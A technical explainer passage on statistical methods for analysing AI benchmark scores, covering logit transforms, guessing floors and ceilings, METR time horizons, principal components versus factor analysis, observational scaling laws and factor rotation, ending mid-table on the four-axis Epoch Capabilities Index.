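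The Bayesian version also estimates how much slopes typically vary across all benchmarks, which should constrain the estimated slope, and hence the difficulty, of a new benchmark with few scores. It includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but it keeps all of those models' scores, including those near 0 and 100%. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, so the published range for any other model describes its position relative to them.

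### Remedies and their costs

An analyst can apply the logit transform to every score before running an ordinary factor analysis, but this magnifies small differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70, even if the extra point is luck.

Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have no finite logit, so the analyst has to replace them with slightly less extreme values. A zero becomes −6.9 if the replacement is 0.1%, and −4.6 if it is 1%. On a benchmark with 50 problems, a model that solves none could have a true success rate of up to about 6%, which has a logit of −2.8. A few such zeros can dominate a benchmark's correlations, so the choice of replacement matters. Fitting the curve to the untransformed scores, as the ECI does, avoids magnifying these scores but needs more complex software than a standard factor analysis.

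Rank correlation, which Epoch AI used to compare benchmarks, would be 1 for every pair of benchmarks in the four-model example. But among models that all score 98% or 99%, the ranks are mostly noise.

The logit transform also needs a correct guessing floor. On a test with four answer options and a difficulty of 4, the models in the example would score 26%, 34%, 63% and 91%. Each model is 2 units of ability above the last, but the logits of these raw scores rise by only 0.36, 1.18 and 1.81. Subtracting the 25% and dividing by 75% before taking logits corrects this. Without the logit step, this rescaling does not change correlations, because it is linear. Epoch AI rescales this way before fitting the ECI, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* starts each benchmark's curve at its guessing rate.

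Both methods take the guessing rate as known, but scores can fall below it. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that skilled people without specialist training got 22% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question and so a guessing rate of 25%. Rescaling turns this into −4%, which the analyst has to treat as roughly zero. A model can also score below the guessing rate because it often fails to answer in the required format, which is unrelated to the subject of the test.

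Ceilings are harder to correct because someone has to find the flawed problems. For benchmarks with a known error rate, Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. With a ceiling of 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If a model can still get credit on some of the flawed problems, this correction raises scores too much.

Without an audit, the analyst can estimate the ceiling from the scores. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* suggests this as one of two options for future work, so that the model doesn't treat saturation as extreme difficulty. But if the best three models score 88%, 89% and 90%, the ceiling may be 90%, or the benchmark may have a shallow slope and some very hard questions. The analyst can't tell which until clearly stronger models arrive and either stall at 90% or pass it.

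Results for individual questions would recover much of the information lost in averaging. Consider a benchmark in which half the questions have a difficulty of −4 and half a difficulty of +4, all with a slope of 1. A model with ability −2 scores 44%, and one with ability +2 scores 56%, so progress appears to stall halfway up the scale. Neither the logit transform nor a ceiling would correct this. An item response model would handle it correctly because it gives every question its own difficulty.

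Results for individual questions are often unavailable, however, and analyzing them requires the right method. Suppose 90% of models answer one question correctly, 10% answer another correctly, and every model that gets the hard question also gets the easy one. The pattern fits a single ability perfectly, but the ordinary correlation between the two questions is only 0.11. A standard factor analysis of right and wrong answers would therefore make difficulty factors more likely.

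Finally, the analyst can drop saturated benchmarks. This is simple and removes columns that no longer separate recent models, but those columns still separate older models and may be the only link between older models and newer ones. Epoch AI added older benchmarks to the ECI because a wider range of difficulties makes its estimates more precise. Dropping only the individual scores above 95% is worse, because whether a score is missing then depends on the score itself, and the strongest models would lose their best results.

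When a table of scores spans several years, fitting a curve with a floor and a ceiling is usually better than transforming or deleting scores. If a second factor appears in the raw percentages but not in the curved model, it is probably a difficulty factor.

### The upper limit of the time horizon

METR's time horizon has no maximum value, but it has a measurement limit for much the same reason. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Task length corresponds to difficulty in the ECI, and the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to capability.

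To locate the crossing, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes. If a model completes 80% of 8-hour tasks and 70% of 16-hour tasks, and no task is longer than 16 hours, extending the logistic curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 48 hours. A success rate of 65% on the 16-hour tasks would instead give 28 hours, and 75% would give 226 hours. METR's actual fit is steadier because it uses tasks of all lengths, but it also extrapolates beyond the longest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then.

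This limits any comparison with the ECI. If an analyst enters 16 hours for every model beyond the limit, the best models all tie, and the relation between the two metrics flattens at the top. Leaving those models out restricts the comparison to weaker ones. Extrapolated values can be very inaccurate and are usually too high. The most defensible entry is "at least 16 hours". Statisticians call this a censored value, and likelihood methods can use it directly.

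The analyst should also use the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Five models spaced 5 points apart would then have horizons of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Their ECI scores would correlate at 0.93 with these hours and at 1 with the logarithms.

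## Principal components, common factors and observational scaling laws

Principal component analysis and common factor analysis both reduce scores on many benchmarks to a few dimensions, but they treat variance unique to one benchmark differently. This difference affects the percentage of variance an analyst reports as explained and how well the result predicts scores on benchmarks left out of the analysis.

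### Two ways to account for the variance

Both methods start from the correlation matrix $R$. Principal component analysis splits the whole matrix, diagonal included, into one piece per component:

$$R = \ell_1 v_1 v_1^\top + \ell_2 v_2 v_2^\top + \dots + \ell_p v_p v_p^\top$$

Here $v_k$ is a list of weights, one for each of the $p$ benchmarks, and $\ell_k$ is the variance of the resulting weighted sum. The analyst keeps the few components with the largest variances. The method makes no assumption about what causes the scores.

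Common factor analysis does make such an assumption, and sets aside part of each benchmark's variance:

$$R \approx \Lambda\Lambda^\top + \Psi$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. $\Psi$ is zero off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the variance of one benchmark's specific part. The factors have to reproduce only the correlations between different benchmarks.

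In the earlier example of four benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, a single common factor explains 70% of the variance, while the first principal component explains 77.5%. The component explains 7.5 points more because it is a sum of the benchmarks, so each benchmark is used partly to explain itself. For $p$ benchmarks that all correlate at $r$, the excess is $(1-r)/p$, so it is largest when benchmarks are few and weakly correlated.

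The 77.5% also overstates how well the component would predict a fifth benchmark. If the fifth correlates with the others at 0.7 too, the component explains

$$\frac{p\,r^2}{1+(p-1)r}$$

of its variance, or 63%. With ten benchmarks in the table, the component explains 73% of the variance inside the table and 67% of a new benchmark's variance. Both figures approach 70% as the table grows.

Factor analysis predicts no better in this example, because the best estimate of the factor is also an equally weighted sum. It has an advantage when some benchmarks are noisier than others. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and a third has a loading of 0.6, the first principal component gives the third 85% of the weight of each of the others. The best estimate of the factor gives each benchmark a weight proportional to $\lambda_j/(1-\lambda_j^2)$, so the third gets only 20%.

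The disadvantage of common factor analysis is that the analyst has to estimate a specific variance for every benchmark, and the estimates can be impossible. If one benchmark correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, and those two correlate at 0.75 with each other, the one-factor model implies that the common factor explains 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.75, or 108%, of the first benchmark's variance, which leaves −8% for its specific variance. Statisticians call this a Heywood case, and small samples make it more likely.

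The choice of method also affects the residuals. Removing the first principal component from the four-benchmark table leaves residuals that correlate at −1/3 between any two benchmarks, even though the benchmarks' specific parts are uncorrelated. With forty benchmarks, this artificial correlation shrinks to −0.03. Common factors are therefore safer than principal components when looking for patterns in the residuals of a small table.

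### Observational scaling laws

The best-known use of principal components on AI benchmarks is a forecasting method published by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in 2024. A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training (roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens). Researchers normally fit one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues wanted to use the many existing public models instead. But model families convert compute into performance at very different rates. The largest BLOOM model used 4.6 times as much training compute as Llama-2 7B but scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 44% for Llama-2 7B.

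Their method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* has three steps:

1. **Extract components.** The analyst reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a short list of component scores, $S_m$.
2. **Relate the components to compute within each family.** For model $m$ in family $f$, $S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$, where $C_m$ is training compute. Each family has its own slopes $\theta_f$ and intercepts $\nu_f$.
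3. **Predict a harder task with an S-shaped curve.** Accuracy on the task is approximately $(1-h) + h\,\sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The floor $1-h$ can be at most 0.2 and was zero in most fits.

The forecast needs only the component scores and the curve, so it works for models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The link to compute makes the result easier to interpret, because the analyst can express a model's capability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it.

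The main table covered 77 base models (models without instruction training) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, with fewer than 1% of the cells empty. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. All benchmarks contribute to the first component, which Ruan and colleagues called general capability. The second, which they called reasoning, emphasises mathematics and coding. The third mostly reflects programming.

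These percentages partly depend on scale. The researchers centred each benchmark's scores but did not standardise them, so benchmarks with a wider spread count for more. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, ranged from 27% to 89%, while scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranged only from 32% to 60%. In the extreme case of two uncorrelated benchmarks with standard deviations of 20 and 10 points, the first component would be the benchmark with the wider spread, and it would explain 80% of the variance. The real benchmarks do correlate, so scale is not the whole explanation, but the paper's 80% is not comparable with figures from standardised tables.

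The second component may partly be a difficulty factor, because the analysis used untransformed scores. HellaSwag scores rise from 27% for the smallest Pythia model to 70% for the largest, while MMLU scores stay near the guessing rate of 25%. Between Llama-2 7B and 70B, HellaSwag scores rise by only 10 points and MMLU scores by 26. A single ability would produce this pattern on an easy benchmark and a hard one.

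But difficulty can't explain every difference between benchmarks. Meta made CodeLlama 7B by training Llama-2 7B further, mostly on code. Its score on HumanEval rose from 13% to 34%, while HellaSwag fell from 78% to 61% and MMLU from 44% to 31%. A change in a single ability would have moved all three scores in the same direction.

The programming component shows how the two extraction methods differ. HumanEval was the only programming benchmark in the table, so a common factor model would treat most of the component's variance as specific to HumanEval. Keeping the component was still useful for prediction, because HumanEval turned out to be important for forecasting performance on agent tasks. The same variance may be common in a table with more programming benchmarks.

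The evidence that the first component rises linearly with log compute is weaker than it looks. Within model families, linear fits had an $R^2$ above 0.9, but many families have only a few models. If three models are evenly spaced in log compute and the score on the first component rises with each, $R^2$ is at least 0.75. It exceeds 0.9 whenever the middle model's score is between 21% and 79% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

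### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan and colleagues tested the forecasts by fitting the curves on 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and predicting the scores of the other 30. Earlier researchers had called four of the target tasks emergent because small models score near chance on them and larger ones suddenly do well. These tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues used a lower compute limit and removed GSM8K from the table, since it also tests arithmetic.

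Predictions from the components had smaller squared errors than predictions from training compute or model size. The fitted curves also suggest why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. A tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute adds 2.0 to the logit for word unscrambling, which would take a model from 10% to 45%. For three-digit subtraction it adds 5.5, which would take a model from 10% to 96%, and that rise would look like a jump if only a few models were plotted.

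The researchers used three components partly because three gave the best predictions on most tasks, so the held-out results influenced the method. To guard against this, they published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts for the four emergent tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off but followed the trend. In the original tests, the forecast was less accurate for another task described as emergent, transcribing words into phonetic symbols.

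The agent results are based on much less data. The researchers used instruction-trained models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. They held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, although the held-out models scored more than 10 points above those used for fitting. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

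This work is now mainly of historical interest because its newest models date from 2024. But it shows that, for the models it covers, ordinary benchmark scores contained much of the information needed to predict performance on the agent tasks of the time.

### Shared skills and family efficiency

The observational method needs benchmark scores for the model whose performance it predicts, so it can't forecast a model that nobody has trained yet. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, addressed this problem. In the basic version of their method, the score on benchmark $j$ is

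$$c_j + (1-c_j)\,\sigma(\lambda_j \cdot \theta + b_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the guessing rate, $b_j$ sets how easy the benchmark is, and $\lambda_j$ holds its loadings on a few skills $\theta$. For a model in family $f$ with $s$ parameters and $t$ training tokens, the level of skill $k$ is

$$\theta_k = a_{fk} + \beta_{k1}\log s + \beta_{k2}\log t + \beta_{k3}\log s \,\log t$$

All families share the slopes $\beta$ and differ only in the intercept $a_{fk}$, which represents a family's efficiency, so one model from a family is enough to estimate its intercept. Size and tokens enter separately, so two models with equal training compute can have different skills.

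Sharing skills and slopes reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, 3 skills and 53 families, the method has 228, while a separate compute curve for each benchmark, with its own intercept for each family, would take 672. The loadings work as in factor analysis, but a model's size, number of tokens and family completely determine its skills, so two models that match on all three must get the same predicted scores.

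The data covered 30 model families, or 53 when base and instruction-trained versions count separately, and 12 benchmarks from two versions of a public leaderboard for open models. To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues left out all but the smallest model of one family at a time and predicted the scores of the larger ones. They then repeated the test, keeping the two smallest models. The version that combined benchmarks into shared skills had far fewer parameters than a version without shared skills, and its average error was similar or lower. The version without shared skills typically missed by 1 to 8 percentage points per family on the older leaderboard, and a baseline that predicted one principal component from compute typically missed by 5 to 11 points.

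That baseline adapts the observational method, which Ruan and colleagues designed for existing models. In a direct comparison on that original task, the two methods predicted the performance of the held-out Llama 3 70B models about equally well.

### Prediction intervals

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) kept the shared slopes but assumed that the family intercepts come from a normal distribution, instead of estimating each one separately. Their data covered 285 models from 170 families, so a separate estimate would often have relied on a single model. Assuming a common distribution uses information from other families to stabilize the estimate for a family with little data.

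They also give each benchmark its own noise level, as in a common factor model. If $\mu$ is the expected score on benchmark $j$, the variance of the actual score is $\mu(1-\mu)/(1+\phi_j)$, where a larger $\phi_j$ means less noise. The noise therefore shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%, as in the Bayesian version of the ECI.

The researchers used a statistical criterion to settle on four skills. They tied each skill to one benchmark that could load only on that skill: MATH, IFEval (following precise instructions), HellaSwag and BBH (logic and language puzzles). These benchmarks make the skills easier to interpret, but the researchers chose them in advance, so the skills' names are not a finding of the analysis. The skills can correlate, unlike principal components, which are uncorrelated by construction. Model families that were efficient at the BBH skill also tended to be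 efficient at the MATH and HellaSwag skills, with correlations above 0.5.

The method gives a 95% interval for each predicted score. Cai and colleagues tested these intervals by withholding ten larger models, such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B, while keeping smaller members of their families in the data. Nearly all of the intervals contained the actual score, but intervals that are too wide would also do well on this test, and the ten models come from only six developers' families. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories. Cai and colleagues say that most of the width comes from noise in the scores, so estimating the statistical model's parameters more precisely would narrow the intervals only slightly.

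### Why good predictions do not identify abilities

All three methods show that the table can be compressed and that weaker models' scores help to forecast those of stronger ones. However, many different sets of skills would give the same forecasts. Suppose one analyst describes models by their reasoning and knowledge, while another uses the sum and difference of the two. With suitable loadings, both predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so we can't use predictive accuracy to choose between the descriptions.

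Maia Polo and colleagues found no one-to-one match between the skills in their model and the principal components, although both predicted about equally well. Instruction following was a clear skill when they used three skills, but it merged with others when they used two, and the interpretation no longer held with four. XWinograd, which tests whether models understand pronouns in several languages, has the largest weight in the observational formula for three-digit subtraction. The formula may predict well, but it's not a plausible account of how models subtract.

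The names also matter when developers use them to make decisions. Both Maia Polo and colleagues and Cai and colleagues calculated how to divide a fixed training budget between a larger model and more training data in order to maximise one skill. With a budget of about $10^{21}$ operations, they got these results:

| Skill | Analysis | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, including MATH and GSM8K | Maia Polo and colleagues | 0.93 billion | 0.18 trillion |
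| Mathematics, anchored to MATH | Cai and colleagues | 0.07 billion | 2.39 trillion |
| Knowledge, including HellaSwag | Maia Polo and colleagues | 0.16 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Common sense, anchored to HellaSwag | Cai and colleagues | 1.12 billion | 0.15 trillion |

The two analyses use overlapping data and nearly the same equation for skills but give opposite advice. For mathematics and reasoning, one recommends the largest model that the limits allow, and the other recommends the smallest. For knowledge and common sense, the recommendations are reversed. The skills are not identical, since the reasoning skill also includes BBH, for which Cai and colleagues likewise recommend a large model. But a developer who read only the skills' names would not know that a skill's definition could reverse the advice.

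Showing that a dimension is an ability requires evidence beyond model fit, such as the effects of training that should change one skill but not others. Instruction training raised the instruction-following skill in every model family that Maia Polo and colleagues plotted, as expected from its name. However, that skill depends heavily on one benchmark, IFEval. A stronger test would be whether the same training raises scores on other instruction-following benchmarks not used to define the skill.

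## Choosing how many factors to keep and how to rotate them

A table with forty benchmarks has up to forty principal components, most of which are noise. The analyst has to decide how many to keep, and then how to rotate the axes so that each one is easy to interpret. Researchers who analysed language-model scores have variously reported one, two, three or eight factors. They had different models and benchmarks, but they also used different rules for counting factors, which can give different answers for the same table.

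### Rules for keeping factors

An example where the correct number of factors is known shows how the rules work. Suppose half the benchmarks in a table test mathematics and half test knowledge, with correlations of 0.80 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.48 between benchmarks of different kinds. Two is the smallest number of factors that can produce this pattern exactly.

The most common rule is to keep every principal component with an eigenvalue above 1. A component's eigenvalue is its variance, so each component kept has more variance than a single standardised benchmark. With three benchmarks of each kind, the two largest eigenvalues are 4.04 and 1.16, so the analyst correctly keeps two components. With two benchmarks of each kind, they are 2.76 and 0.84, so the analyst keeps only one, although the models have not changed.

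In a small table, a strong first component can make it impossible for a second to have an eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalues of Krakauer's five-benchmark table add up to 5, and the first is 4.50, so the other four total only 0.5 and none of them could exceed 1. Krakauer still cites the fact that only one eigenvalue exceeds 1 as support for a single factor.

In a large table, the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1 tends to keep too many. If 60 models had random scores on 44 benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1 by chance. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a real table of this size and kept eight common factors, using the eigenvalue rule and a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Noise is unlikely to account for all seven of the smaller factors. One real factor that explains half the variance, plus noise,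 would also give about eight eigenvalues above 1 in a table of this size, but those eight components would explain only about 70% of the variance.

Maimon and colleagues also tested how stable the eight factors were. When they removed a random 30% of the models, all eight reappeared, shifted by less than 14°. This is fairly good evidence of stability, although each run still shared most of its models with the original. Removing one benchmark at a time shifted the factors by at most 2.4°, but this test is weaker because a chance pattern among the same 60 models would also remain. When they tried six or seven factors, some merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra ones looked redundant. However, they used the eight-factor solution as the reference, so any smaller solution was bound to look incomplete.

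A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst looks for the point where they level off instead of applying a fixed threshold. In the example with six benchmarks, the eigenvalues are 4.04, 1.16 and then four of 0.20. One analyst might see the bend after the first eigenvalue, where the drop is largest, and another after the second, where the line becomes flat. Real plots are less clear because noise makes the small eigenvalues decline gradually.

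Parallel analysis sets the cutoff by comparison with random data instead of by eye. A computer generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one, often by shuffling each of its columns, and the analyst keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding ones in the random tables. The cutoff therefore depends on the number of models. With six benchmarks and 30 models, the second eigenvalue in random data averages about 1.3, so the analyst would drop the real second factor, whose eigenvalue is 1.16. With 500 models, the random average falls to about 1.1, and the analyst would keep the factor.

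Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. This is strong evidence for a general factor but weaker evidence that it is the only factor. Parallel analysis compares the second eigenvalue with eigenvalues from data that contain no factors, even when the first factor explains most of the variance. In the usual version, a second component in this table would have needed an eigenvalue of about 1.3, which is more than half of the variance the general factor left unexplained. Versions that compare only shared variance are less strict.

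Fit indices measure how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations. The comparative fit index (CFI) and the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) measure the improvement over a model in which no benchmarks are related, and a perfect fit scores 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the misfit relative to the model's complexity, and a perfect fit scores 0. Researchers usually want the CFI and TLI above 0.90 or 0.95 and the RMSEA below about 0.08. Adding factors always brings the model closer to the observed correlations, so the analyst needs a penalty for complexity. The Hull method selects the number of factors beyond which adding more improves the fit only slightly.

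*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied the Hull method to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a standardised collection of language-model tests, and kept three factors. The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26. The researchers attributed this to the small sample, which is plausible because these indices look worse when there are hardly more models than tasks. A Bayesian analysis that assigned each task to a single factor also found three factors, but it used the same 29 models, so it can't show whether the factors would appear in others.

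Held-out prediction is a more practical test of how many dimensions to keep. The analyst hides some of the known scores, predicts them with one, two, three or more dimensions, and keeps the number with the smallest error. Adding dimensions eventually makes the predictions worse because the extra ones fit noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got the smallest error with two dimensions, both on raw percentages and after a logit transform. Two dimensions also worked best for predicting newer models' logit scores from those of older models.

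This rule finds how many dimensions the data can support, which may be fewer than exist. Fitting one dimension to their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks means estimating 216 numbers, or about one for every twelve scores. Three dimensions require 642, or one for every four scores, so including a weak but real third dimension could easily add more error than it removes. Their error measure was also a median, so a skill that matters for only a tenth of the scores would barely change it.

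Even a count of two depends on whether the analyst includes the overall offset that the final prediction method gives each model. This offset works like a general factor with equal loadings, and the method adds two dimensions to it, so each model is described by three numbers.

### Rotating the axes

The factors that an analyst keeps can still take several forms. In the mathematics and knowledge example, suppose every benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor. A second factor contrasts the two kinds of benchmark, with loadings of +0.4 for mathematics and −0.4 for knowledge. When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other:

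- Same kind: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80
- Different kinds: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48

Rotating the axes by 45° replaces loadings $(a, b)$ with $((a+b)/\sqrt{2},\ (a-b)/\sqrt{2})$. The mathematics benchmarks now load at 0.85 and 0.28, and the knowledge benchmarks at 0.28 and 0.85. The implied correlations are still 0.80 and 0.48, so no test of fit can distinguish the original interpretation, one general ability plus a contrast, from the new one, a mathematics skill and a knowledge skill.

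The same holds for any number of factors. If $T$ is a rotation matrix, then

$$(\Lambda T)(\Lambda T)^\top = \Lambda T T^\top \Lambda^\top = \Lambda\Lambda^\top$$

so the rotated loadings reproduce exactly the same correlations. The models' factor scores turn with the axes. A model one standard deviation above average on the general factor, and one towards mathematics on the contrast, becomes a model 1.41 standard deviations above average in mathematics and exactly average in knowledge.

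Orthogonal rotations keep the factors uncorrelated. The most popular is varimax, which makes each factor's loadings as uneven as possible, with some large and the rest near zero. This makes factors easier to name, but it also tends to break up a general factor, because a general factor has large loadings on every benchmark. Failing to find a general factor after applying varimax is therefore an expected result of the rotation and doesn't show that none exists.

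Oblique rotations let the factors correlate. In the example, each benchmark can have a loading of 0.89 on its own skill and zero on the other, with a correlation of 0.6 between the skills. Correlated factors are often the most natural way to describe abilities, but the loadings are no longer correlations between benchmarks and factors, so they can exceed 1. TruthfulQA, for example, has a loading of 1.03 on the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' oblique solution.

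A general factor can explain a correlation of 0.6 between two skills. A higher-order model places this factor above the skills, so it affects benchmarks only through them. If mathematics and knowledge each have a loading of 0.77 on the general factor, they correlate at 0.6. A bifactor model connects the general factor directly to every benchmark and adds a separate factor for each group of benchmarks, with all factors uncorrelated. In the example, each benchmark has a loading of 0.69 on the general factor and 0.57 on its group factor.

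All of these descriptions explain 80% of the variance and imply the same correlations:

| Description | Factors | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| General factor plus contrast | 2 | 64% |
| Two uncorrelated skills | 2 | 40% |
| Two correlated skills | 2 | 40% |
| Bifactor: general factor plus two group factors | 3 | 48% |

So even the number of factors depends partly on how the analyst chooses to describe the data. An analyst can sometimes use real data to distinguish a higher-order model from a bifactor one, because the higher-order model restricts how the loadings may vary within a group of benchmarks. Doing so requires several benchmarks per group and scores from many AI models.

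The three factors of Burnell and colleagues show how little a higher-order model may add. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. If a single higher-order factor explains these correlations, the square of comprehension's loading on it is 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, or 0.997. The "general" factor would then be almost identical to comprehension, with loadings of only 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. The model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so its exact fit is no evidence for it. The correlations are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the smallest that runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

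### Why published counts differ

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) had the largest sample. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 were left, partly by dropping models with similar names and the same number of parameters. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. They found a general factor and one group factor, which combined domain knowledge with reading and writing.

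| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Count | Share for the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, oblique rotation | 3 | 33%, after rotation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 1 general, 1 group | About 66% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalue above 1, plus an 85% threshold | 8 | At least 85% for all eight together |
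| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Held-out prediction | 2 | 78–90%, in small complete subtables |

Krakauer cites the 66% figure for the study by Ilić and Gignac, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite 85%, possibly from an earlier version of the study.

The 33% and 75% in the last column differ partly because Burnell and colleagues chose to rotate their factors, which spread the shared variance over all three. The average correlation between their 27 tasks was 0.56, so an equally weighted sum of the tasks would explain (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component would explain at least as much. Their table therefore contains a strong general dimension too.

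The 78–90% also calls for caution because Zeng and Papailiopoulos could compute these shares only on subtables where every model had a score on every benchmark. The subtable with the most benchmarks had 13, but it covered only six models. Six models can differ from their average in at most five directions, so the first two components would explain at least 40% of the variance even in data with no structure. The subtable with 42 models had only four benchmarks.

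The number of factors depends on which models and tests are in the table. Burnell and colleagues used 29 models, including both base models and instruction-trained ones. The instruction-trained models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50), which helps to explain why language modelling became a separate factor. The choice of tests also contributed, since four of the 27 measured language modelling directly. This factor could not have appeared in a table of chatbots scored only on questions with right answers.

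Benchmarks can also share a scoring method. Maimon and colleagues tested classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and generation tasks, in which the model writes its own answer. They scored the generation tasks with another language model, DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of the strongest tasks on their factor for everyday language understanding are classification tasks, while the strongest tasks on their factor for reading and summarising documents are generation tasks. The researchers argue that their factors reflect the skills behind the tasks rather than the format, and they have counterexamples, such as two very similar classification tasks that fall on different factors. But if DeepSeek-R1 favours some models' writing, it would raise those models' scores on all the generation tasks, which could contribute to a factor.

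Some factors in that study are also much weaker than others. The strongest benchmark on the factor for social and ethical judgment has a loading of 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of that benchmark's variance. The eight skill scores also agreed less with an outside measure than a simple average of the task scores did. For 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers they prefer, compared with about 0.86 for the simple average.

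The second dimension that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search (finding information over many steps) and competition mathematics. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than GPT-5.5. The age of the tests may partly explain the split, because two of the five benchmarks at the search and mathematics end are competitions from 2026, while the models at the opposite end are mostly older. This dimension is less certain than the general one because it comes from a table in which the method filled in the 77% of cells that were missing. The researchers checked the general dimension using the published scores alone and found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

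Studies can also appear to disagree because they use different names. Ilić and Gignac classify HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, as fluid reasoning. Burnell and colleagues labelled it domain knowledge before their analysis, but it then loaded at 0.88 on their comprehension factor. The loadings are therefore a better basis for comparison than the names.

### Four axes instead of one

The four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows how many assumptions an analyst may need to get a stable answer from a sparse table of scores. Its developers wanted to place people and AI models on the same scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single index can't rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

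The model gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four loadings, none of them negative. It replaces the ECI's single capability with the sum of the abilities, weighted by the loadings. Because the abilities are added, a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The developers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fitting procedure didn't converge. A compromise between the two versions worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

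Ruling out negative loadings removes some of the freedom to rotate. In the mathematics and knowledge example, it excludes the solution with a general factor and a contrast, because the contrast has loadings of −0.4. The two-skill solution can still turn by about 18° in either direction before a loading becomes negative. The model therefore assumes separate skills rather than a general factor with contrasts, but the exact direction of each skill still has to be determined from the data.

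The data were too sparse to do this. Only 6% of the cells had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. When the developers ran the calculation several times from scratch, the runs split between two different sets of axes. They then added two assumptions about order:

- **People:** a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee of experts is at least as good as one of its members. This is a strict rule.
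- **Model families:** each new release in a series, such as the Claude Opus models, is probably better than the one before, and more so after a longer gap. The data can override this expectation.

With the assumption about people alone, the runs still disagreed about the axes. With both assumptions, they agreed. The developers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it:

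| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
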